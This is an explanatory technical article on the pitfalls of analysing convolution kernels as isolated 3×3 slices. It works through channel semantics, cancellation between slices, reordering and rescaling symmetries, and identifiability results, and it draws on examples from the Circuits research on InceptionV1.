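# Pitfalls of analysing deep-layer convolution kernels as isolated per-channel 2D slices

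## What a 2D slice of a convolution kernel is

A convolutional neural network processes images through a series of layers, using numerical weights learned from example data. Most of these are convolution layers, which slide small grids of weights across an input, multiply the weights by the input values they cover, and add up the products. The weights of one such layer make up its convolution kernel. To study what training has produced, researchers often cut kernels into their smallest two-dimensional pieces, called 2D slices, which are typically 3×3 grids, and analyse them in bulk.

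### The weight tensor

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel. A convolution layer takes in one set of channels and outputs another, and the number of channels tends to grow with depth. In the VGG networks from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), the first layer outputs 64 channels and the last convolution layers output 512. The numbers in a channel are called its activations.

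The weights of a layer form a four-dimensional array, or tensor, of shape [output channels, input channels, k, k], where k is the side of the small grid. Write X_i for input channel i, Y_o for output channel o, and W_{o,i} for the k×k grid that joins the two. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, a study of networks that keep some of their weights random, put the operation of the layer in one line, which in this notation reads:

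Y_o = Σ_i W_{o,i} * X_i

The star stands for convolution. To compute it for a 3×3 grid, lay the grid over a 3×3 patch of the input channel, multiply each weight by the activation beneath it, add the nine products, write the total at that position, and move on by a pixel. Spelled out for position (p, q), with a and b each running over −1, 0 and 1, the formula becomes:

Y_o(p, q) = Σ_i Σ_{a,b} W_{o,i}(a, b) · X_i(p + a, q + b)

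The inner sum covers one input channel, and the outer sum adds the results over all input channels. The layer outputs only this total, plus a constant bias in many layers, so later layers never receive the separate maps W_{o,i} * X_i.

A slice W_{o,i} is the k×k grid of weights connecting input channel i to output channel o. Together, all the slices that feed output channel o form that channel's full kernel. In a standard convolution, every output channel has its own slice for every input channel.

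The literature has no settled word for either object, and papers use "filter" for both. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the ResNet family of networks, gives the design rule that the "number of filters" doubles whenever the width and height of the channels halve. That number counts output channels, so each filter is a full kernel. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), a survey of more than 1.4 billion slices from published networks, counts a layer's filters as the number of input channels times the number of output channels, so each filter is a slice. For a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, the first convention gives 512 filters and the second gives 262,144. "Kernel" is not much clearer. *GaborNet* (2019) shows the 96 "convolutional kernels of size 11×11×3" in the first layer of AlexNet, the network that won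 the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Each of those is a full kernel with three slices, so the layer holds 288 slices. A reader who meets a claim about "most filters" in a network has to work out whether it refers to full kernels or slices.

### Why first-layer slices can be read as pictures

Suppose a slice whose three rows are all (−1, 0, 1) connects the photograph's red channel to some output channel. Over a patch where red is uniform, the products cancel and the total is 0. Over a patch where red is 0 in the left column and 1 in the right column, the total is 3. The slice therefore responds to a vertical edge where red increases from left to right, and this pattern is visible when the nine weights are printed as shades of grey. This interpretation works because we already know what the input channel represents, and it represents red in every photograph and every network.

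Trained first layers bear this out. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, observed that networks trained on natural images nearly all end up with first-layer weights that resemble Gabor filters or blobs of colour. A Gabor filter is a striped wave that fades away from its centre. Its real-valued form is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(ωx′ + ψ)

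where x′ and y′ are the image coordinates turned to the direction of the stripes, ω sets how closely the stripes are spaced, ψ shifts them sideways, and σ sets how quickly they fade. It responds to edges and fine stripes at one orientation. The pattern appears under very different training objectives, with and without labelled images, and it is so regular that, according to Yosinski and colleagues, practitioners who get anything else suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug.

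Even in the first layer, though, a kernel is usually readable only when viewed whole, with its three slices shown as the red, green and blue channels of one small image. A kernel that responds to orange against blue, for example, might have a positive blob in the red slice, a weaker positive blob in the green and a negative blob in the blue. The colour contrast is visible only when the three slices are viewed together.

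At the second layer, the input channels are the outputs of the first layer instead of red, green and blue. Depending on what the first layer learned in training, one channel may hold a map of vertical edges and another a map of greenish patches. The slice with rows (−1, 0, 1) still computes right minus left, but its nine weights don't show what the subtracted values represent. The next section works through a small layer by hand to show how much the meaning of a fixed slice can change.

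Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) observe in *Visualizing Weights* that papers on vision networks often show first-layer weights, because these connect directly to the colour channels, and often report aggregate statistics of weights. Papers seldom show individual weights from the hidden layers, which lie between the first layer and the output. One reason is that a full kernel with hundreds of input channels cannot be printed as one colour image. Fixing one input channel and one output channel gives a 2D array that can be plotted. As Voss and colleagues point out, the plot does not show what the input and output represent, and they use other techniques to find out.

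Yosinski and colleagues measured how closely a deep layer depends on the particular channels it receives, in an experiment designed for another purpose. They trained an eight-layer network on 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then kept its first n layers fixed, reset the layers above to random values and retrained those on the same 500 classes. The new network did as well as the original when one or two layers were kept, but worse when three to six were kept, most clearly at four and five, even though the kept layers had already supported a good solution to the same task. They concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had adapted to each other during training in a way that the upper layers could not relearn alone. The experiment did not examine slices, so it is indirect evidence here, but it suggests that a middle layer's weights and the channels they act on are best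 thought of as one product of training.

### The scale of one deep layer

Deep layers with 512 input and 512 output channels are common. The 19-layer VGG network has seven of them, all with 3×3 grids, and the 34-layer ResNet has five. Each such layer contains 512 × 512 = 262,144 slices of nine weights each, or 2,359,296 weights in total. The first layer of VGG has only 3 × 64 = 192 slices, few enough to print on a page. Looking at every slice of the deep layer for one second each would take about three days without a break.

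Each output channel in this layer has a kernel of 512 slices, with 4,608 weights in total. Each activation in the channel is a sum of 512 contributions, and any single slice supplies only one of them.

### Batch normalisation and ReLU

Batch normalisation and an activation function usually come between one convolution and the next. He and colleagues apply batch normalisation immediately after each convolution, then ReLU as the activation function.

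ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)). Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger convolution. ReLU is applied to the sum Y_o, not to each slice's contribution separately, so whether one slice's contribution shows up in the output depends on the other slices in the same full kernel. ReLU also ensures that the channels entering a deep layer of a network like VGG contain no negative numbers. If the first-layer slice with rows (−1, 0, 1) is the only nonzero slice in its full kernel, an edge where red decreases from left to right gives a negative total, which ReLU replaces with zero, so the network needs another output channel to register that edge.

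Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to make training faster, keeps the activations of each channel in a steady range. During training, networks process images in small groups called batches. For each channel the method takes the mean and the variance over every image in the batch and, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, over every location in the image as well. It subtracts the mean and divides by the square root of the variance. It then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β, one pair for each channel:

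y = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. After training, the mean and variance stay fixed, so the step reduces to one multiplication and one addition per channel. Ioffe and Szegedy also note that the scale of the weights before the step does not affect its output. If every weight in a full kernel doubles, the mean and the square root of the variance double too, which cancels the change. In a network with batch normalisation, larger weights alone therefore do not show that one full kernel matters more than another.

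### Depthwise and pointwise convolution

A single standard convolution layer both compares neighbouring positions within each channel and combines the channels. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) introduced a family of networks, small enough for phones, that use a separate layer for each operation.

The first is a depthwise convolution. It applies one slice to each input channel and does not sum across channels, so Y_i = W_i * X_i. The second is a pointwise convolution, with k = 1. Each of its "grids" is a single number, and the sum over channels becomes Y_o = Σ_i w_{o,i} · X_i, a weighted sum of the channels at each position that ignores neighbouring positions. *MobileNetV2* (2018) describes this second layer as "responsible for building new features". Together, the two layers are called a depthwise separable convolution.

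The saving is large. For a layer with 512 channels in and out and 3×3 grids, the weights come to:

| Layer | 3×3 slices | Weights in the slices | Weights in the 1×1 step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolution | 262,144 | 2,359,296 | none | 2,359,296 |
| Depthwise, then pointwise | 512 | 4,608 | 262,144 | 266,752 |

The separable version has about one ninth as many weights. Nearly all of them combine channels, and the slices make up less than 2% of the total. Howard and colleagues report that MobileNet reached 70.6% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below the 71.7% of the same network with standard convolutions.

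*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) compares standard and depthwise separable layers. With N input and M output channels, a standard layer learns N × M separate slices and sums the results of N of them for each output channel. A separable layer learns N slices, produces N maps, and builds every output channel from those same maps. If there is no other operation between the two steps, the separable layer is equivalent to a standard layer in which all M slices for a given input channel are multiples of one grid. MobileNets put batch normalisation and ReLU between the steps, which breaks the exact equivalence. A depthwise slice also produces a complete channel, whereas a slice in a standard layer supplies only one term of a sum. In a deep layer, the depthwise slice's input is still a learned channel.

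### Slices as points in nine dimensions

Hundreds of thousands of slices are too many to inspect by eye, so surveys usually summarise them with principal component analysis (PCA). A 3×3 slice is nine numbers, so it can be treated as a point in nine-dimensional space, and a layer's slices form a cloud of points. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud spreads most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest spread at right angles to those already found, until it has nine. Each direction is also nine numbers, so it can be drawn as a 3×3 grid. Every slice equals the average slice plus a weighted sum of the nine grids.

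Gavrikov and Keuper stack n slices as the rows of an n × 9 matrix, subtract the average row, and apply singular value decomposition. This gives the nine directions and a number σ_j that measures the spread along each. Direction j's share of the total variance is σ_j² / (σ_1² + … + σ_9²). If every slice in a layer were a multiple of the grid whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1), the first direction's share would be 100%. If all the weights were independent random numbers with the same variance, each direction's share would be about one ninth. To compare only the shapes of slices, Gavrikov and Keuper first divide each slice by its largest absolute weight, so that a faint edge and a strong edge count equally.

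The calculation needs only the file of weights, with no images and no run of the network, so slices are easy to extract and count in any quantity. It also ignores the channels. Each row of the matrix holds nine weights but doesn't record which input channel they act on or which output channel they feed, and shuffling the rows doesn't change the results. The same is true of any pooled slice statistics, which are computed from all the slices of a layer, a network or a group of networks together.

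## A small layer worked by hand: one slice, several meanings

The slice E has three identical rows, (−1, 0, 1), so it subtracts the input values on the left from those on the right. The meaning of this difference depends on what the input channel represents and on the other slices in the same full kernel. Examples with one or two input channels are enough to show how much the meaning can change while E stays the same.

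### What the input channel holds

Suppose an input channel has the values (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) in each row of a 3×3 patch. Applying E to the patch gives 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4.

If the channel holds brightness, 2.4 means the photograph gets brighter from left to right, and E has detected a vertical edge. If the channel instead holds a texture feature learned by an earlier layer, with high activations on grass or gravel and low ones on smooth surfaces, the same 2.4 marks the border of a textured region. Both sides of that border may be equally bright, so E applied to brightness could give 0 at the same spot. On a channel that responds to car wheels, 2.4 means there is a wheel to the right and none to the left, as there would be near the left-hand end of a car seen from the side, even if there is no edge there.

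Distances change too. VGG halves the width and height of its channels four times before the last group of convolution layers, so neighbouring activations there are 16 pixels apart in the photograph, and E compares places 32 pixels apart.

The weights in E don't even determine the direction of an edge. A network could learn a darkness channel, equal to 1 minus brightness, as easily as a brightness channel. In the darkness channel, the patch above has the values (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), so E gives −2.4. If no other slice contributes, ReLU turns the total into 0.

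An input channel can also be a map of edges already. Take a single row of pixels, leave out ReLU, and let D(q) = X(q + 1) − X(q − 1) be the edge map that E's row computes from brightness X. Applying the same row again gives:

D(q + 1) − D(q − 1) = X(q + 2) − 2X(q) + X(q − 2)

This is large where the middle is darker than both sides, so E applied to its own output responds to dark vertical lines.

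*Visualizing Weights* (Voss et al.) compares the problem to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Every instruction is visible, but "subtract register 4 from register 7" explains little until someone works out what the registers hold. Researchers have worked out what some channels of the InceptionV1 network represent, and the slices for those channels become readable.

### Slices that cancel and slices that combine

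Now let two input channels feed one output channel:

Y = W_1 * X_1 + W_2 * X_2

Suppose channel 2 is an exact copy of channel 1. Then Y = (W_1 + W_2) * X_1, so only the sum of the two slices affects the output. If W_1 = E and W_2 = −E, the sum is zero and Y is zero for every photograph, but a survey that counts shapes would still record two clean edge detectors.

Conversely, two slices that look like noise can sum to E. Let W_1 have the rows (2, −2, 1), (0, 4, −4) and (−3, 0, 7), and let W_2 have the rows (−3, 2, 0), (−1, −4, 5) and (2, 0, −6). Every row of their sum is (−1, 0, 1), which gives E. For any grid R, the pair E + R and −R also sums to E.

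The channels need not be identical for this to matter. Let channel 2 be channel 1 shifted by one pixel, so that X_2(p, q) = X_1(p, q + 1). Give each slice a single nonzero weight, at its centre: −1 in W_1 and +1 in W_2. Then:

Y(p, q) = X_1(p, q + 1) − X_1(p, q)

Together, the two single dots detect vertical edges. For a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1, the output at the first three positions is 0, 1, 0. Replacing each dot with a full column, −1s in the left column of W_1 and +1s in the centre column of W_2, reproduces E exactly. Neither slice contains both positive and negative weights, so no test for edge shapes would pick out either one.

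Real channels are more likely to be correlated than to be copies. Suppose two channels have the same standard deviation s and correlation ρ, and we move weight δ from channel 1 to channel 2 at the same position. The output changes by δ(X_2 − X_1), which has standard deviation δs√(2(1 − ρ)). Any constant difference between the channels can go into the bias. The standard deviation of the change is 0.32δs for ρ = 0.95 and 0.14δs for ρ = 0.99, compared with δs if the weight were deleted instead of moved. The more alike two channels are, the less the output changes when weight moves from one slice to the other, and the less the training data determine how the weight is divided.

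*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys weight changes that leave a network's behaviour unchanged. It uses the term "data-dependent symmetry" for a change that preserves the output on a given set of inputs but not necessarily on others. For example, if channel 2 equals channel 1 on every photograph in the training set, moving weight between them is a data-dependent symmetry, even if the channels would differ on some other image. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that found parameter symmetries beyond toy cases, in several architectures including trained transformers.

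Most training includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which discourages pairs like E + R and −R, where large weights cancel. For two identical channels, the pair that computes E with the smallest penalty has half of E in each slice, so both slices keep the right shape. But with the shifted channel, the pair with the smallest penalty has the rows (−1, 0, ½) in W_1 and (0, ½, 0) in W_2. Its sum of squares per row is 1.5, against 2 for E alone. The first slice is a lopsided edge and the second a vertical bar, though together they compute only E.

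Combining weights across layers can make a strong influence look negligible if the ReLU between them is ignored. Voss and colleagues sometimes multiply out the weights of successive layers, leaving out the ReLUs, to see how a channel depends on channels two layers back. For some channels that detect boundaries in either direction, the multiplied weights nearly vanish because excitation in one direction cancels inhibition in the other. The earlier channels still influence these channels strongly, exciting them in some images and inhibiting them in others. Cancellation between slices of one full kernel is real, because their outputs are summed before the ReLU.

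### Reordering and rescaling channels

So far the input channels were given and the slices varied. In a trained network both come out of the same process, and some changes to the channels can be undone exactly by changing the slices that read them. Write the hidden channels as H_j and the layer after them as Y_o:

H_j = ReLU(Σ_i V_{j,i} * X_i + b_j)

Y_o = Σ_j W_{o,j} * H_j

Swapping hidden channels 1 and 2 does not change what the network computes. The swap exchanges their full kernels V_1 and V_2, their biases, and the slices W_{o,1} and W_{o,2} for every output o, so each Y_o is the same sum with two terms in a different order. This permutation symmetry holds for any activation function that treats all channels alike. A layer of 512 channels has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits.

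Channel 37 in one network therefore has no particular relation to channel 37 in another, even if the two share an architecture and training data. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) write in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* that networks trained from different random starts are far apart in their weights but may be close once the order of the neurons is taken into account. Methods for merging two trained networks, such as the well-known *Git Re-Basin* by Ainsworth and colleagues, first reorder the channels of one network to line up with those of the other, then combine the weights.

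The other exact freedom arises because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive number c. With c = 10, an input of 2 gives 20 instead of 2, and an input of −3 gives 0 either way. If we multiply every weight in the full kernel V_j and the bias b_j by c, the channel H_j becomes cH_j. If we then divide the slice W_{o,j} by c for every output o, the product W_{o,j} * H_j stays the same. This is called rescaling symmetry. In a network with batch normalisation, we would rescale γ and β instead of the kernel and bias, because scaling the kernel alone has no effect.

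If c is 100, a slice E applied to the rescaled channel shrinks to rows of (−0.01, 0, 0.01). Anyone who treats weights smaller than 0.02 in magnitude as zero would record an empty slice, although the network's behaviour hasn't changed. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore normalises the parameters of ReLU networks before comparing them. Weight decay limits this freedom to rescale somewhat, because it pulls each channel's incoming and outgoing weights towards a particular balance, but the number of small weights then depends on the training settings.

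Rescaling multiplies all nine weights in a slice by the same factor, so it never changes the slice's shape. It cannot change the slice's sign either, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). According to Zhao and colleagues' survey, however, any hidden unit in a tanh network can change sign as long as its outgoing weights do too. E and −E would therefore be interchangeable in such a network.

### Why ReLU blocks mixing

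Channel mixing replaces each channel with a weighted sum of channels, which changes the shapes of the slices. Whether a network allows mixing depends on what lies between the two layers.

If no nonlinearity separates the two layers, we can replace the hidden channels H with AH for any invertible matrix A. Folding A⁻¹ into the next layer's weights keeps the output unchanged, but each new slice is a weighted sum of the old ones. This applies, for example, to a spatial layer followed directly by a pointwise one, a pair that Gavrikov and Keuper fold into a single kernel.

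If there is a ReLU between two layers, the second layer usually can't undo a rotation of the first layer's output channels. Suppose two channels have the values 1 and −1 at some position before the ReLU. After it, they are 1 and 0. Rotating the channels by 45 degrees before the ReLU replaces the two values with their sum and the second minus the first, each divided by √2. This gives 0 and −√2, and ReLU turns both into 0. No weights in the next layer can recover the 1.

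A short argument shows which matrices do work. Let z be the list of channel values before ReLU, and suppose that for every z the next layer can undo the change with some fixed matrix B:

ReLU(Az) = B · ReLU(z)

- Set one channel to −1 and the rest to 0. ReLU gives all zeros on the right, so the left side must be zero too. That forces every entry in the matching column of A to be zero or positive.
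- It follows that for any z without negative values neither ReLU has an effect, so Az = Bz, and B equals A.
- Suppose some row of A had two positive entries, a and b. Set the channel belonging to a to 1 and the channel belonging to b to −1. The right side gives a for that row, but the left side gives ReLU(a − b), which is smaller.

Each row of A can therefore have only one nonzero entry, which must be positive. Such a matrix only reorders the channels and multiplies each by a positive number.

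The argument assumes that every combination of values can occur. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, construct a case where this fails because two hidden units stay positive for every input. ReLU passes both through unchanged, so the interface is effectively linear, and any mixing close enough to the identity to keep both units positive leaves the output unchanged. In a convolutional network with batch normalisation, a channel would behave this way only if its β were several times its γ, so that even unusually low activations stayed above zero.

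### How far the function fixes the weights

One reply to this objection depends on identifiability, which here means whether reordering and positive rescaling are the only changes that preserve a ReLU network's behaviour. If they were, the function a network computes would determine the shape of every slice, and only the slice's place in the order and its scale would be arbitrary. The slice's meaning would still depend on its input channel, but its shape would be a property of the function rather than of the particular weights used to express it.

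Results for ReLU networks rely on the creases in the network's output. The output is piecewise linear, made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs where some hidden unit switches on or off. A unit computing ReLU(2x − y − 1) creates a crease along the line y = 2x − 1, and that line determines the weights 2, −1 and −1 up to a common factor. Creases from deeper layers bend where they cross creases from earlier ones, and the size of the bend shows how strongly the two units are connected.

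Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned this into a method for recovering a network from its answers to chosen inputs. They proved that the boundaries between the flat pieces determine the architecture and all hidden weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling, under these conditions:

- The network is fully connected, meaning that each unit takes a weighted sum of every unit in the layer below.
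- No two neighbouring pieces with different on-off patterns happen to compute the same linear function.
- The boundaries of any two connected units cross somewhere.
- The network lies outside an exceptional set of measure zero, which randomly chosen weights would hit with probability zero.

In experiments, their algorithm reconstructed the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. They also showed that the conditions matter, because a set of networks with positive measure has equivalents beyond those produced by reordering and rescaling.

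In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) considered fully connected networks with a single output whose layers never get wider with depth and have at least two units each. For every such architecture, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling, at least among "general" networks, a class that excludes degenerate cases but includes almost all networks. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that such a network exists for each architecture, not that training will produce one.

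Grillo and Montúfar removed the restriction on widths. Any fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights, so these networks stay identifiable under small changes. But many of the same architectures also have an open set of weights that are not identifiable, even though no unit could be removed from the network. The pair of always-positive units belongs to this second case. Nobody knows how large the two sets are. Zhao and colleagues' survey reports an empirical finding by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick that a network is more likely to have no hidden symmetries if its input and layers are wider, and less likely if it is deeper. Deep convolutional networks are both wide and deep, so it's hard to say how likely they are to have hidden symmetries.

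None of these theorems carries over directly to convolutions. A convolution can be written as a fully connected layer, but nearly all the weights in that layer are zero and the others repeat at every position. Phuong and Lampert's general networks have no zero weights, so their theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks written this way. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, treat convolutional and residual networks directly. They prove that, among maps of the whole parameter space that meet a smoothness condition called quasianalyticity, only positive channel scaling and channel permutation preserve the network's function. Because such a map must work for every setting of the weights, the theorem doesn't rule out other function-preserving changes in particular networks, such as those with always-positive units.

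Deng and colleagues' counting method shows how small the universal continuous freedom is. Each hidden channel that can be rescaled removes one degree of freedom from the weights. In a 3×3 layer with 512 channels in and out, rescaling the outputs removes 512 degrees of freedom, about 0.02% of the number of weights.

The reply therefore holds for exact equality. For many ReLU networks, a slice's shape is fixed up to scale, even though you can't tell from its nine numbers what it detects. However, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that no general description of equivalent weights is known for ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer. Identifiability also concerns only networks that agree exactly on every input in some region. Phuong and Lampert distinguish it from inverse stability, the question of whether networks with nearly equal functions must have nearly equal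 weights. Two channels with a correlation of 0.99 count as different under the theorems, but a network trained on a finite set of photographs can move weight between them with little effect on its loss.

### Two slices rotated by 45 degrees

Where the interface is linear, the shapes themselves are no longer fixed. Let slice a have three rows of (−1, 0, 1), which makes it E again, and let slice b have three rows of (1, 2, 1), a soft vertical bar. Slice a reads channel X_1, slice b reads X_2, and the output is a * X_1 + b * X_2. Rotate the two channels by 45 degrees:

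X_1′ = (X_1 − X_2)/√2 and X_2′ = (X_1 + X_2)/√2

The slices that preserve the output follow the same pattern:

a′ = (a − b)/√2, with rows (−2, −2, 0)/√2

b′ = (a + b)/√2, with rows (0, 2, 2)/√2

When we multiply out a′ * X_1′ + b′ * X_2′, the cross terms cancel, leaving a * X_1 + b * X_2. The layer computes the same thing, but its slices are now a negative band over the left two columns and a positive band over the right two, instead of an edge and a centred bar. Someone counting edge detectors would find one before the rotation and none after it.

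Something does stay the same. The outer product of a row with itself is the 3×3 table of all products of its entries. For (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1), the two tables add up to:

| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| centre | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| right | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The rotated row (−2, −2, 0)/√2 contributes a 2 to each of the four cells at the top left, and (0, 2, 2)/√2 contributes a 2 to each of the four at the bottom right. They sum to the same table, which is the second moment of the slices. Orthogonal mixing, which rotates or reflects the channels, doesn't change it. If the slices are the rows of a matrix W, the second moment is WᵀW. Mixing the channels with an orthogonal matrix Q gives WᵀQᵀQW, which equals WᵀW because QᵀQ is the identity.

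PCA normally subtracts the average slice first, which breaks the invariance. Before the rotation, a and b differ by a multiple of (1, 1, 0), so centred PCA gives rows of (1, 1, 0) as the only direction of variation. After the rotation, a′ and b′ differ by a multiple of (1, 2, 1), so it gives rows of (1, 2, 1) instead. In a large layer whose average slice is close to zero, centring makes little difference. Dividing each slice by its largest weight also breaks the invariance, whatever the average is.

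Mixing that is invertible but not orthogonal also changes the second moment. If we keep X_1 and replace X_2 with X_2 − X_1, the slices become a + b and b, with rows (0, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 1), and the centre entry of the table is now 8 instead of 4. The span of the slices, which is the set of all their weighted sums, does not change. In every row above, the middle weight equals the sum of the other two, and no invertible mixing can alter that. The span is seldom informative in practice, though, because nine sufficiently different 3×3 slices span every possible 3×3 grid, and a deep layer has far more than nine.

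### What each statistic can detect

The table lists common ways of describing a layer's slices against the changes worked out above. The first four changes do not alter the network's function, although for the two kinds of mixing this holds only at a linear interface. A statistic about the function should therefore stay the same under them.

| Statistic | Reordering channels | Positive rescaling | Orthogonal mixing | Any invertible mixing | Shuffling slices among channel pairs |
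|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Function of the network* | *same* | *same* | *same* | *same* | *destroyed* |
| Index-by-index comparison of slices | changes | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Histogram of shapes, each slice normalised separately | same | same | changes | changes | same |
| Share of weights below a fixed threshold | same | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Second moment, without centring or normalising | same | changes | same | changes | same |
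| Span of the slices | same | same | same | same | same |

Comparing slices by index is the worst choice for two separately trained networks, since it measures the arbitrary order of the channels. A pooled histogram of normalised slices works well where a ReLU follows every convolution. In that case, reordering channels and rescaling them by positive factors are normally the only changes that leave the network's function exactly the same, and neither affects the histogram or anything computed from it, including PCA on normalised slices. Where two layers meet with no nonlinearity between them, the histogram depends on an arbitrary choice of channels. It makes more sense to fold those layers together before looking at shapes, because the mixing of the channels between them cancels in the folded kernel.

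The last column is a different test, in which two slices in a layer trade places. The layer has two input channels, brightness and wheels, and two output channels. E is applied to brightness and contributes to output 1. A slice with a single 1 at its centre, which copies its input, is applied to wheels and contributes to output 2. The other two slices are zero, so the layer outputs a map of brightness edges and a map of wheels. After E and the copying slice are exchanged, output 1 is a copy of the brightness channel, and output 2 responds where there is a wheel to the right and none to the left. Later layers that learned to use brightness edges and wheels now receive neither. Yet the layer still contains one edge slice, one copying slice and two zero slices, and every pooled statistic is unchanged.

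In a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, the damage would be far greater, since every output would sum the results of 512 slices applied to the wrong channels. The number of ways to arrange the layer's 262,144 slices has about 1.3 million digits. The number of arrangements that only reorder the input and output channels, with the neighbouring layers adjusted to match, has about 2,300 digits. Nearly all the other arrangements would ruin a trained network's performance.

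## Curve, car and frequency detectors in InceptionV1: slices read with their channels named

The Circuits thread, a series of articles from 2020 and 2021 in the online journal *Distill*, is the most sustained attempt to identify what hidden channels respond to and to read the slices between them. Most of the work concerns InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier whose layers include, in order of depth, conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4c. The articles usually use "neuron" to mean an output channel.

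*Visualizing Weights*, the methods article, names three barriers that may have kept researchers from inspecting hidden weights. The first is a lack of context, since a plotted slice doesn't show what its input and output represent. The second is that the interesting relation between two channels may run through the layers between them, so no single weight tensor contains it. The third is scale, since each channel connects to so many others that researchers have to choose which connections to look at.

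### Labelling both ends of a slice

To supply the missing context, Voss and colleagues choose an output channel, pick the input channels with the largest weights to it, and print those slices side by side. They label each slice with a picture of what its input channel responds to, and label the output channel the same way. Where two families of related channels interact, they arrange the slices in a grid, with input channels along one side and output channels along the other.

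The pictures come from feature visualisation, which starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make one channel's activation as high as possible. Because each change is made to raise the activation, the final image shows something that causes the channel to respond, not just something correlated with its response. In the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah concludes that nobody can understand the weights before understanding the neurons they connect.

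A picture of what a channel responds to most strongly can miss its weaker responses. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives seven arguments that the channels it calls curve detectors do detect curves. Four of these do not use the weights between hidden layers. They rely on feature visualisation, on the ImageNet photographs that activate each channel, on artificial drawings of curves, and on photographs that the researchers rotate until one detector stops responding and the next one starts. If the labels came from the weights, using them to explain the weights would be circular.

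### Large curves from small ones

The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each prefers one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors from earlier in the network. The slices connecting the simpler curve detectors to those in mixed3b are 5×5 grids.

When a simple detector and a full detector share an orientation, the slice between them has strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. When their orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative. For example, a 5×5 slice might have 1s in the middle three places of its top row and at both ends of its second row, and 0s elsewhere. If the simple detector has an activation of 1 at each of those five positions, the slice contributes 5.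 If the five activations lie in a straight line along the middle row instead, it contributes 0. In the slice for the opposing orientation, the five weights are −1, so small curves that bend the wrong way at those positions subtract 5.

The input to the first of these slices is a map of small curves, so the slice measures whether small curves line up along a larger one. If it is printed without labels, it looks like an arch, and anyone who assumed its input was brightness would expect it to respond to bright arches.

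Readers can also use the grid of slices to check the orientation labels, which they can't do with a single slice. As the orientation of the full detector changes, the pattern of weights rotates with it. Where two orientations are close but not equal, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that fits better. The orientations come from tests on images, so the weights would be unlikely to rotate with them if the labels were wrong.

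In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account more stringently by building a small network by hand to carry out the algorithm they had read from the weights. On synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, the handmade detectors' responses approximated those of the originals. This shows that the algorithm is enough to produce most of the behaviour on such curves. It doesn't rule out other influences on photographs, and Olah and colleagues say there are many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

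There is a complication for anyone who wants to compare these grids with a survey of stored weights, because the network's weight file does not contain them. Many channels in the mixed layers come from a two-step branch. A pointwise convolution first squeezes the input into a small number of channels, known as a bottleneck, and a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution then acts on the bottleneck channels. Write v_{m,i} for the pointwise weight from input channel i to bottleneck channel m, and W_{o,m} for the stored slice from m to output channel o. The grid that Olah and colleagues display is then:

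U_{o,i} = Σ_m v_{m,i} · W_{o,m}

This is a weighted sum of stored slices, and it ignores the ReLU between the two steps. A survey of the file would count the slices W_{o,m} instead. According to *Visualizing Weights*, the bottleneck channels these slices act on often respond to several unrelated things, because so much information has to pass through so few channels. The arcs therefore appear in the product U, and a survey of the stored slices might find nothing like them.

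### Windows above wheels

In mixed4c, a layer in the middle to later part of the network, one channel responds to cars. Its slices for window channels have positive weights towards the top, and its slices for wheel channels have them towards the bottom. Without the channel labels, a reader can see only that some grids are top-heavy and others bottom-heavy. If the two sets of slices were swapped between the input channels, the output channel would respond to wheels above windows, as in a photograph of an overturned car.

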